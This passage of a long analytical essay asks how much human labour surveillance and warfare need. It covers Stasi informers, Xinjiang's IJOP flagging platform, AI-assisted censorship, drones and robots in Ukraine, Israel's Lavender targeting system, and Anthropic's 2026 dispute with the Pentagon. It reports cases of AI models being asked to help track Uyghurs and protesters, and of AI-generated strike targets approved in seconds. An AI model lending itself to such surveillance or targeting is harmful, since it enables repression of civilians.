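16,400,000 ÷ (91,000 + 180,000) ≈ 60.

The Soviet KGB had one employee for almost 600 inhabitants, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*.

Many of these people did not watch anyone. About 10,000 employees worked in foreign espionage, 11,000 men served in a guard regiment, and perhaps a third of the staff had jobs such as archivist or doctor. Most informers reported on what happened where they worked or lived. About 5,400 informers, or 3%, worked directly against suspected opponents.

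The Stasi built up its network after June 1953, when a workers' uprising took it by surprise and Soviet tanks had to save the government. Because the state punished open disagreement, people hid their opinions, and officials could not learn what the public thought from newspapers or elections. They needed informants to listen in pubs and at family parties.

Recruiting and running an informer took a Stasi officer a lot of work. He first decided what sort of person could supply the information he wanted, then secretly investigated a candidate's views, career and family. He usually waited until their second or third conversation to say who he worked for. The recruit then normally wrote out a pledge by hand and chose a code name. Afterwards the officer met the informer every few weeks to collect reports, assign tasks and talk about the informer's personal worries. In the department responsible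 for the churches and the opposition, more than 200 of the 461 employees ran informers, according to Stasi-Mediathek.

In 1986 the Stasi listened to almost 2.6 million telephone calls and wrote about 170,000 reports on them. A bug in someone's flat needed a listening post within 300 metres. Staff who read copies of letters could check up to 800 a day. According to BStU's *About the Archives*, the Stasi's surviving records fill 111 kilometres of shelves, including about 12 kilometres of file cards from some 5,700 indexes.

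BStU, the agency that looked after the Stasi's records, exaggerated when it claimed that employees and informers kept all of East German society under "total surveillance". Most people had no private telephone to tap. The Stasi also made only limited use of *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), in which officers secretly ruined an opponent's career, reputation or relationships, because it took too much labour and they couldn't be sure it would work.

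Surveillance also did lasting harm. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), compared neighbouring counties on either side of East German district borders, because some district offices used more informers than others. Counties with more informers had less trust and weaker economies after reunification, which supports Arendt's view that terror weakens the society it controls.

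### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

The Stasi knew a good deal about the protests in Leipzig. On Monday evenings, people left peace prayers at the Nikolaikirche and marched through the city. After several thousand marched on 2 October, the head of the local Stasi sent East Berlin an encrypted report, which Stasi-Mediathek has published. On 7 October, the state's fortieth anniversary, the police and Stasi arrested about 1,200 demonstrators across the country. East Germany's leaders had publicly defended that June's killings in Beijing. According to Museum in der Runden Ecke, a museum in the Stasi's former Leipzig offices, the leaders openly threatened to use firearms at the next Monday march.

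About 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting in Leipzig on 9 October, but at least 70,000 people marched. The plan was to break up the march at the central station. According to Chronik der Mauer, the interior ministry's chief of staff realised the forces could not push so many people off the ring road. Helmut Hackenberg, the Party official in charge of the operation, ordered his forces to take no active measures unless demonstrators attacked them or committed "hostile" acts.

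No attacks came. The Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* describes how activists had handed out 30,000 leaflets asking both sides to avoid violence. Several Party officials had also joined a public appeal for calm. The Leipzig police chief suggested a retreat. Hackenberg telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, to ask whether to stop the march, but the marchers had passed the station before Krenz gave him an answer.

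Nobody knows whether the security forces would have obeyed an order to shoot. Schneider wrote in 1990, in *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig (October 9, 1989)*, that it was still unclear whether such an order existed. *9 October in Leipzig* says the forces withdrew when no order to intervene came from Berlin. Many factory militia members did not want to act against their own people and left the Party, according to Stasi-Mediathek. Soviet troops, who had crushed the 1953 uprising, stayed in their barracks.

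The Stasi did fail to understand the country as a whole. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) argues that the Stasi shared the Party's ideological biases, so its reports encouraged the leadership to resist reform. By 6 November it was telling Krenz, the new Party leader, that many Party members had also turned against the leadership (Bundesarchiv). Better reports might have led to earlier concessions, but they would not have settled Hackenberg's decision on 9 October. He could see the crowd, but he didn't know whether Berlin or his own men would support him if he ordered violence against it.

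The Stasi's employees were armed, but they did not use their weapons when the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November or when citizens occupied their offices that winter.

### How the platform in Xinjiang flagged people

China's government says its campaign in Xinjiang is a response to terrorism, including a 2014 bombing at a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. After Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's Party secretary in 2016, the government greatly expanded surveillance and detained up to one million of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps. Officials used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to help decide whom to investigate.

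Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* is based on a phone app that officials used to communicate with the platform. The organization and a German security company reverse-engineered a version from November 2017. They could not log in or examine the central system, so they could see what officials were asked to do through the app, but not how often each type of alert led to detention.

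The platform collected data from cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect phones and computers, and records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Officials entered other details by hand, including people's height, blood type, religious practice and relatives abroad. The platform linked all this to each person's national identity number.

Suppose a man in Kashgar lends his car to his cousin. When the cousin buys petrol, a camera at the station reads the number plate, and he has to swipe his identity card. The process then runs roughly as follows:

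1. The platform compares the card with the car's registration and finds that the names differ.
2. It sends an "investigative mission" to an official's phone, with details of the car and the people involved.
3. The official questions the driver or the owner and selects a reason from a menu, such as borrowing the car from a relative.
4. He may also have to check a phone for suspicious software. The app lists 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp.
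5. He reports whether the case needs further investigation by the police.

Using an unusual amount of electricity, staying abroad "too long" or having a relative with a new phone number could also prompt an investigation. When a person on a watch list passed through a checkpoint, the platform could send officers instructions to collect more information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately. Much of this seems to have relied on simple if-then rules rather than sophisticated prediction, though Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system used more advanced methods.

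The app also monitored the officials, recording their location when they submitted information and scoring how well they completed their tasks. That made shirking harder, because an official who invented a home visit might leave a record that he had been somewhere else. Officials from ethnic minorities had particular reason to comply, since the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal.

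According to a leaked government bulletin published in *China Cables* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2019), the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention. They could hardly have investigated each case carefully in that time.

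### The people behind the platform

Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted official job advertisements to estimate how fast Xinjiang's police grew. In the year after Chen took office in August 2016, the region advertised more than 90,000 security jobs, about as many as the Stasi's full-time staff. Most were for low-ranking assistants, many of whom worked at the thousands of small "convenience police stations" on street corners. In *Securitizing Xinjiang* (2020), Zenz and Leibold argue that these jobs also gave members of ethnic minorities a steady income from the system that watched their communities. The authorities may not have filled every post, but the advertisements indicate how many staff they thought they needed.

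Human Rights Watch reports that, in addition to police, the authorities had since 2014 sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit and monitor residents. Another campaign, which began in October 2016, required officials to stay regularly in Muslim families' homes, where they asked questions and entered the answers into apps. Families apparently could not refuse. State media later said that more than 1.1 million officials were taking part, or about one for every 12 Turkic Muslims in the region.

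The camps needed guards, teachers, cooks and people to watch the cameras. Nobody has published a reliable count of their staff. If the camps held a million and had one employee for every ten detainees, they would have employed 100,000 people.

Software in Xinjiang therefore added to people's work rather than simply replacing informers. The platform produced more leads than the Stasi's card indexes could have, and someone had to deal with each one. One official described colleagues whose eyes were red from exhaustion. The comparison with East Germany has limits, because the visiting officials had other jobs and China's aims were much broader. The Stasi mainly wanted to detect and disrupt opposition, while the authorities in Xinjiang were detaining a large part of a population and trying to change its religion and daily habits.

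A state may also need fewer people to watch a population once that population is frightened enough. When Associated Press journalists visited Xinjiang in 2021, they found fewer visible checkpoints and police than before, but residents were still afraid to talk. By then, many former camp detainees had received long prison sentences.

Elsewhere in China, the state also depends on informers. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei used local government figures to estimate that 0.73% to 1.1% of the population were informers. The upper figure matches the share in East Germany in 1989. Pei concludes that China's surveillance relies more on organisation and labour than on advanced technology.

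### What surveillance does to protest

Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, argues that AI could make repression depend much less on people. A largely automated police force would need fewer officers, and machines would not hesitate to use violence, as soldiers might. Current systems are not yet this automated. Tokson describes Chinese police robots that recognise a wanted person and follow him until human officers arrive.

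The best evidence on whether the technology already reduces protest is *AI-tocracy* (2023), a paper by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. It combines almost 3 million Chinese government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news records of 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

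The technology's effect is difficult to measure because the places that buy the most of it also have the most unrest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which local officials cannot control. Weather that favored protest increased unrest by less in areas that had already bought more facial recognition.

This is good evidence that surveillance discourages some protests, but places that bought the technology may also have hired more police or got better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and his co-authors tried to account for differences such as local wealth, but they could not assign cameras to cities at random.

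Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) studies an earlier system, the Golden Shield Project, which linked police databases and helped the authorities track people online. Chinese counties adopted it at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had adopted it with changes over the same period in counties that had not yet done so. After adopting it, counties arrested more political activists, spent more on public security and spent less on public goods.

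Xu explains this by arguing that a ruler who doesn't know who his enemies are has to keep everyone reasonably content. Once he can identify the most determined opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everybody else. Surveillance in this case seems to have made police officers more useful by supplying more targets, and it did not save money on policing.

### Language models as censors

Keyword filters miss jokes, allusions and new slang, so censors have needed human readers to catch them. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can do some of that reading. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset with 133,000 examples of content for a model to assess. Its instructions gave high priority to material about politics, social unrest and the military, and the examples included complaints about corrupt local police. The newest entries dated from December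 2024. The leak did not show who had built the system or whether anyone had used it on a large scale.

OpenAI has found similar uses by examining the accounts it bans. In February 2025, it reported that users had worked on the code and sales material for a tool meant to monitor Western social media for protests about China. In October, it reported that a user had asked for help planning a system to compare transport bookings with police records and give warnings about Uyghurs and other "high-risk" travellers. These cases show what people in or near the Chinese security services wanted, but OpenAI could not confirm that the tools worked as described.

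The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reported in *The party's AI* (2025) that China was developing language models for minority languages, including Uyghur and Tibetan, partly to monitor public opinion. Such models could reduce the need for trusted officials who speak those languages. Language models could also have done much of the Stasi's listening and typing. Limits on domestic surveillance became an issue in American AI contracts in 2026 partly because AI can analyse conversations cheaply.

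Even here, people still do some of the work. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against the government's critics abroad. The campaign appeared to involve hundreds of people running thousands of fake accounts. China's rules also require people to review politically sensitive functions in generative AI services.

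### Why prediction fails, and when failure matters

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI is good at identifying people the state already suspects but bad at finding unknown opponents in a large population. Their main reason is that serious opponents are rare, which makes false alarms an even bigger problem than for soldiers looking for insurgents in Afghanistan. If a fraction *b* of people are real threats, a system flags a fraction *s* of them and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of everyone else, then the share of flagged people who are real threats is

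*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

In their example, one citizen in 10,000 is a threat and the system is 99% accurate, so *s* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.01. Among a million people, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only around 1% of those flagged would be threats. A stricter threshold would flag fewer innocent people but miss more threats.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that more computing power cannot change this arithmetic. That is true if the error rate stays the same, but a better system could lower it. If *f* fell to 0.0001, about half of the flagged people would be real threats. A language model could also review the flags before any officer saw them, although it might make some of the same mistakes as the first system.

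The other problems they raise are harder to solve with better technology. People adapt by using code words, leaving phones at home or meeting in person, so a system trained on past behaviour misses new opposition. Officials also distort the data to appear vigilant or hide trouble from their superiors. In June 2022, officials in Henan province used the national Covid tracking system to stop people from protesting about frozen bank deposits. They turned the health codes of 1,317 depositors red, which barred them from travelling or entering public places. The authorities later punished five officials for it.

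False alarms limit a ruler only if they cause him problems. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to overwhelm the security services and turn innocent people against the government. In Xinjiang, the authorities had enough staff to act on dubious flags and enough prisons to suppress the resentment. They treated many forms of lawful behaviour as suspicious, so they may not have seen the flags' poor accuracy as a failure. A government that wants to keep most citizens cooperative has more reason to care about mistakes.

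The protests of November 2022 began in Xinjiang itself. On 24 November, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that Covid restrictions had stopped them from escaping. Crowds protested in Urumqi the next day, and the protests soon spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Many people held blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for.

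On 7 December, the government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a failure of algorithmic control, but nearly three years of lockdowns had caused much of the anger. The restrictions were also damaging the economy, and the virus was already spreading despite them, so the protests were probably only part of the reason for the change.

Surveillance did not prevent the crowds from forming, but the police afterwards used phone location data to trace people who had been near the protests. Officers called them, visited their homes and detained some of them.

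## Ukraine and Gaza: how much soldiers' work machines now do

In Xinjiang, software flagged people, and officials went out to question or detain them. Armies have automated more of their work. By late 2026, drones caused most of the casualties in Ukraine, and ground robots carried supplies to many front-line positions. But people still steered nearly all of these machines. In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly used software for another part of a soldier's work, choosing whom to kill.

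### Who counts the drone casualties

Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence agency, estimated in January 2026 that drones cause 70 to 80% of deaths and injuries on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*. Ukraine's figures are similar. Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) reports that the General Staff counted 46,230 Russians killed or irrecoverably wounded in September and attributed 32,739, or 71%, to drones.

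Ukrainian crews film their hits and upload the videos to Delta, the army's battlefield software. A government technology agency, Brave1, checks the videos and awards points, which units exchange for drones and other equipment. The system produces unusually good records, but it also gives units a reason to claim as many hits as they can.

Estimates of the share of casualties caused by drones probably vary more than the actual share does. Dagens' *Even Russia now seems to acknowledge* (2026) puts it at 96% of Russian casualties in March. But Ukraine attributed almost the same number of casualties to drones in March as in September, so the percentages for the two months may be based on different totals. Schmidt (2025), who discloses investments in companies that supply drones to Ukraine, gives 80%. Most of these figures come from people with an interest in the answer, but none is below 70%.

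First-person-view (FPV) drones do most of the killing, but a human pilot flies each one into its target while watching live video from its camera. In June, Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) described the war's drones as still mostly flown by pilots.

### The last stretch of flight

Software has been most successful at taking over the last stage of a drone's flight. The pilot flies towards the target, picks it out on the screen and locks on. The software then follows the target in the camera image and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

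The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) interviewed dozens of soldiers and manufacturers about this for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. According to The Decoder's summary of the findings in *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. A crew needs almost seven drones on average for each hit at a 15% hit rate, but only 1.3 at 75%, so the same pilots could hit about five times as many targets. One company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100.

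Those hit rates come from people who make or use the modules. In September 2026, Brave1 and the defence ministry ran a more demanding test. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. RBC-Ukraine reports that six of the seven companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts. The result is encouraging, but the pass mark was not very strict, because a module that hits only half the time would pass half the time.

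The ministry also said that AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since January, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The rise started from a low base, as the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were about 0.5% of the roughly two million drones it produced.

A person chooses the target before a drone's lock-on guidance takes over, so the guidance does not make the drone an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) finds that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though Russia's V2U comes closest. The same paper later warns that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which seems to contradict that finding. The head of one robotics company estimates that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

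Both armies have strong reasons to automate further. A drone that needs no radio link is much harder to jam. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, also told Reuters that human decisions could eventually slow down a faster system. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* still expects armies to need operators in the medium term. He says a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone could go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

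### Robots on the ground

Drones have made it so dangerous to move within about 20 kilometres of the front that trucks cannot reach many positions. Ukraine increasingly sends small remote-controlled vehicles instead. They completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

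Very few of these missions are attacks. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots, about 95% of tasks involve supplies or evacuation and only 2% are combat. The brigade says that robots now carry all its dead and wounded off the battlefield. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* almost certainly includes supply runs in the more than 9,000 missions in March that it describes as armed. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, put the total for missions of every kind at about 22,000 for the first three months of the year.

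Ground robots break down, get stuck and make easy targets. One brigade was losing two to five a day in late 2025. When a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, his side lost six robots trying to reach him before a seventh brought him out. The army accepts such losses because each destroyed robot may have saved a rescue team. In 2024 the General Staff used a model to predict that systematic use of ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30%, but nobody has published a measurement to compare with that prediction.

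Robots have also taken prisoners. In the summer of 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade sent four of them, each carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives, against a bunker in the Kharkiv region that infantry had twice failed to capture. TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots* gives the brigade's account. The first robot blew up the entrance. The second drove up and stopped, and the Russians inside wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender. Drones then escorted them to Ukrainian lines, according to Hubina (2025), in *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*.

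Video shows the surrender, but *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes the brigade's claim to a world first as hard to corroborate. Human operators controlled the machines from miles away, and human soldiers took custody of the prisoners.

Holding a position is harder than capturing one. The same corps says that a single robot with a machine gun held off Russian troops for 45 days in late 2025, but crews had to service and reload it every 48 hours (Kirichenko 2026, *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*). Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, expects ground drones to struggle to hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry.

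The largest known robot assault seems to have failed. According to Russian sources, 28 Ukrainian ground robots advanced near Lyman in late October 2026, 20 carrying grenade launchers and eight carrying explosives to detonate on arrival. The Russians say they spotted the robots and destroyed them with drones. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) notes that Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack, but war correspondent David Axe also thinks it failed. He adds that Ukraine can afford to try again, since some models cost only a few tens of thousands of dollars.

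### The people behind the machines

A typical FPV strike takes three to six people, according to CSIS. The team needs a pilot, someone to watch the sensor and jamming data, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to approve the attack. Each additional drone generally needs another operator.

A large American drone needs far more people than an FPV team. In 2011 the US Air Force told the Los Angeles Times that keeping one Predator in the air around the clock took 168 people. Published figures for a patrol by its bigger successor, the Reaper, are usually around 180. These counts include pilots and camera operators working in shifts, mechanics, crews who launch and land the aircraft, and analysts who watch the video. If 180 people were split evenly over three shifts, about 60 would be on duty at any moment, or 10 to 20 times as many as in an FPV team. But a Reaper can watch an area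 all day and fire several missiles, while an FPV drone usually flies for less than half an hour and destroys itself.

Fighting a war with small drones takes a great many teams, though each team is small. Russia had 80,000 people in its separate drone forces in early 2026 and planned to have 165,000 by the end of the year, according to Verkkouutiset's *Rintaman huoltoa suojataan massiivisilla verkkojen tunneleilla* (2026). These figures don't include factory workers. Ukraine has more than 200 manufacturers of ground robots alone.

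The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces says his troops cause over a third of Russian losses with 2% of the military's personnel, according to Dagens' *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed* (2026). The military has about a million people, so that would be roughly 20,000. Even if he is right, these troops depend on infantry to stop the Russians from walking past them. Ukraine is still short of tens of thousands of trained infantrymen, and Russia still signs up about 1,000 recruits a day. Zinkevych, who commanded the robot assault at Kharkiv, told CNN that the aim for 2026 was to replace a third of the infantry, which would leave two-thirds in place.

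The biggest claimed saving is in office work. Griselda, a Ukrainian system, transcribes and analyses intercepted Russian messages, and its founder says it replaces 99% of the human labour. Nobody independent seems to have checked this, but it is more plausible than a similar claim about infantry would be, because a wrong transcript is easy to correct and the software doesn't have to work under fire.

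### Lavender and the twenty-second review

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members and looked for similar patterns in other people.

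The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. The army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 10% had only a loose connection to an armed group or none at all. It then approved the lists for general use. Officers spent around 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

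If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. If a proper review took an hour per name, the officer would need more than 4,600 such days.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to check independently that each target met the requirements of international law.

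Outsiders cannot inspect the system, and the figures of 37,000 people, 20 seconds and 10% depend on the six officers' accounts. But other evidence makes the general account more credible. In a February 2023 talk, which The Guardian reported after the denial, the head of AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit described a tool that started from known Hamas members, ranked other people by their similarity to them and applied a threshold. He also stressed that people made the decisions. The New York Times found in December 2024 that the army had loosened its rules at the start of the war, letting mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. This closely matches the limits the six officers described for strikes on junior militants.

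In *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, Radeljić (2026) treats such systems as central to what he calls genocide, but his article is a polemic that builds on earlier reports without confirming them. He argues more usefully that splitting a decision among programmers, analysts, officers and politicians lets each of them blame the others or the machine.

As the officers described it, Lavender kept a person in the process but left him little to judge. Senior officers still made important choices, such as the score above which a man became a target and how many civilians could die with him, but they made them once for thousands of people. In 1989, General Xu asked his superiors whom his men were supposed to hit and who would be responsible. An officer who has only a name, a score and 20 seconds has very little basis for such questions, so he is less likely to refuse, whatever his principles.

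FPV drones, by contrast, take the soldier out of danger, but a pilot chooses the target and watches it until the video feed cuts out.

Critics say that when the United States bombed Iran in 2026, it used AI as Israel had. In *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight*, Batt (2026) accuses the US military of mass-approving targets generated with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic was by then suing the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use, and Batt works for a campaign group that had filed a brief in the case with other organisations. Her article mentions an estimate of more than 1,000 civilian deaths, but it does not show which strikes used AI or how long anyone spent reviewing them.

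### From a front line to a city

A pilot in Ukraine can treat almost anything that moves near the enemy's positions as a target, and Ukrainian software can recognise tanks, vehicles and infantry from about a kilometre away. Targets are harder to identify in a city, where a strike organiser looks just like the person standing next to him and facial recognition can't tell whether a stranger is protesting, watching or walking home. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, warns that machines miss the subtle clues to what people intend, at protests as well as in war.

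To arrest someone they have found, officers also have to get into a building, restrain the right person without killing him, search his flat, take him away and guard him. Machines in Ukraine do hardly any of this. The Russians in the bunker surrendered because the next robot would otherwise have killed them. A government could make that threat to a whole city only if it were prepared to carry it out.

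Russia used drones against civilians in and around Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine that Ukrainian forces had recaptured in 2022. The attacks killed people and emptied neighbourhoods, but they did not make anyone in Kherson obey Russia. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that the attacks amounted to crimes against humanity. Pilots had followed and bombed people on foot, in cars and in ambulances. The commission later found that they had forced thousands to flee. Ukraine has since put up more than 40 kilometres of netting to protect roads in the area.

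That would be enough for a ruler who only wanted to clear the streets, as Iran's did in January 2026. The gunmen who fired into those crowds did not need to tell organisers from bystanders, and drone pilots would not need to either. Nor would a ruler have to wait for autonomous weapons to gain several advantages from drones:

- A crowd cannot bring food to a pilot several kilometres away, or argue with him, as people in Beijing did with the soldiers in stalled convoys.
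- Commanders can watch the pilot's video. A policeman with a rifle can secretly aim wide, but a system like Ukraine's records every hit, and it would show which crews rarely had any.
- Protesters would have little of the jamming equipment and few of the weapons that destroy so many machines at the front, so drones and robots would last longer.

A ruler would still need a crew of three to six people for each strike. They would see their victims more clearly than an artilleryman does, and some might refuse. But he could choose them from his most loyal units, and he would need far fewer people than it takes to hold a street with conscripts and militiamen.

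### The rules so far

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines them as weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Since 2012 it has required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without saying what levels are appropriate. Human Rights Watch says that a Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 on speeding up military AI "apparently removed" this requirement. The directive itself was evidently still in place in June, when a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update it within 90 days.

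Lavender would fall outside the directive's definition because an officer approved each target. CSIS wants to widen the definition to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons without needing a human to intervene. Software would still fall outside it if an officer took only 20 seconds to approve each target.

Countries have discussed an agreement on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in the UN General Assembly to negotiate one, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that at the convention's review conference in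 Geneva in November, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference gave experts two more years to work on a text. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Existing law requires armies using these weapons in war to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. Even a binding agreement in Geneva would probably do little to protect people from their own police, because the convention covers civil wars and wars between states but since 2001 has expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances. A government that sent armed robots against demonstrators would be judged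 under human rights law and its own constitution. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to the police.

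## The Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026: whether a supplier of AI may refuse

The Pentagon's rules allow autonomous weapons, so the AI company Anthropic tried to keep its model, Claude, out of them by contract. Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the government responded by banning Claude from military work. The dispute tests whether a company can refuse in place of soldiers and officials when its software does part of their work.

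### From a $200 million contract to a ban

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Google, OpenAI and xAI held similar contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*. Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

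Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms. It could not see what military users asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if a unit had broken the terms. It also could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

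By then the Pentagon had another complaint. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that he had no objection to how it had used Claude.

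On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might force it to supply Claude without limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to the military and as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

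At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that depended on it had six months to stop. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The United States began bombing Iran the next day. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

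### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. It said it had kept three red lines, which barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language it published allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, and barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, so it can change how much the clause forbids.

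After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause to their agreement in early March barring intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also kept control of the safety software that runs alongside its models. Amodei told his staff that this arrangement was "safety theater", though his company had just lost the business to OpenAI.

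According to press reports, xAI agreed in February to "all lawful use" of its model Grok on classified systems, and Google accepted similar terms in April. Google's contract reportedly says that its AI should not be used for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. OpenAI and Google therefore had written limits similar to Anthropic's. The main difference was that the Pentagon would decide what most of OpenAI's and Google's limits meant.

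### Two laws and two rulings

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress sends challenges under the newer of the two laws straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
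| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

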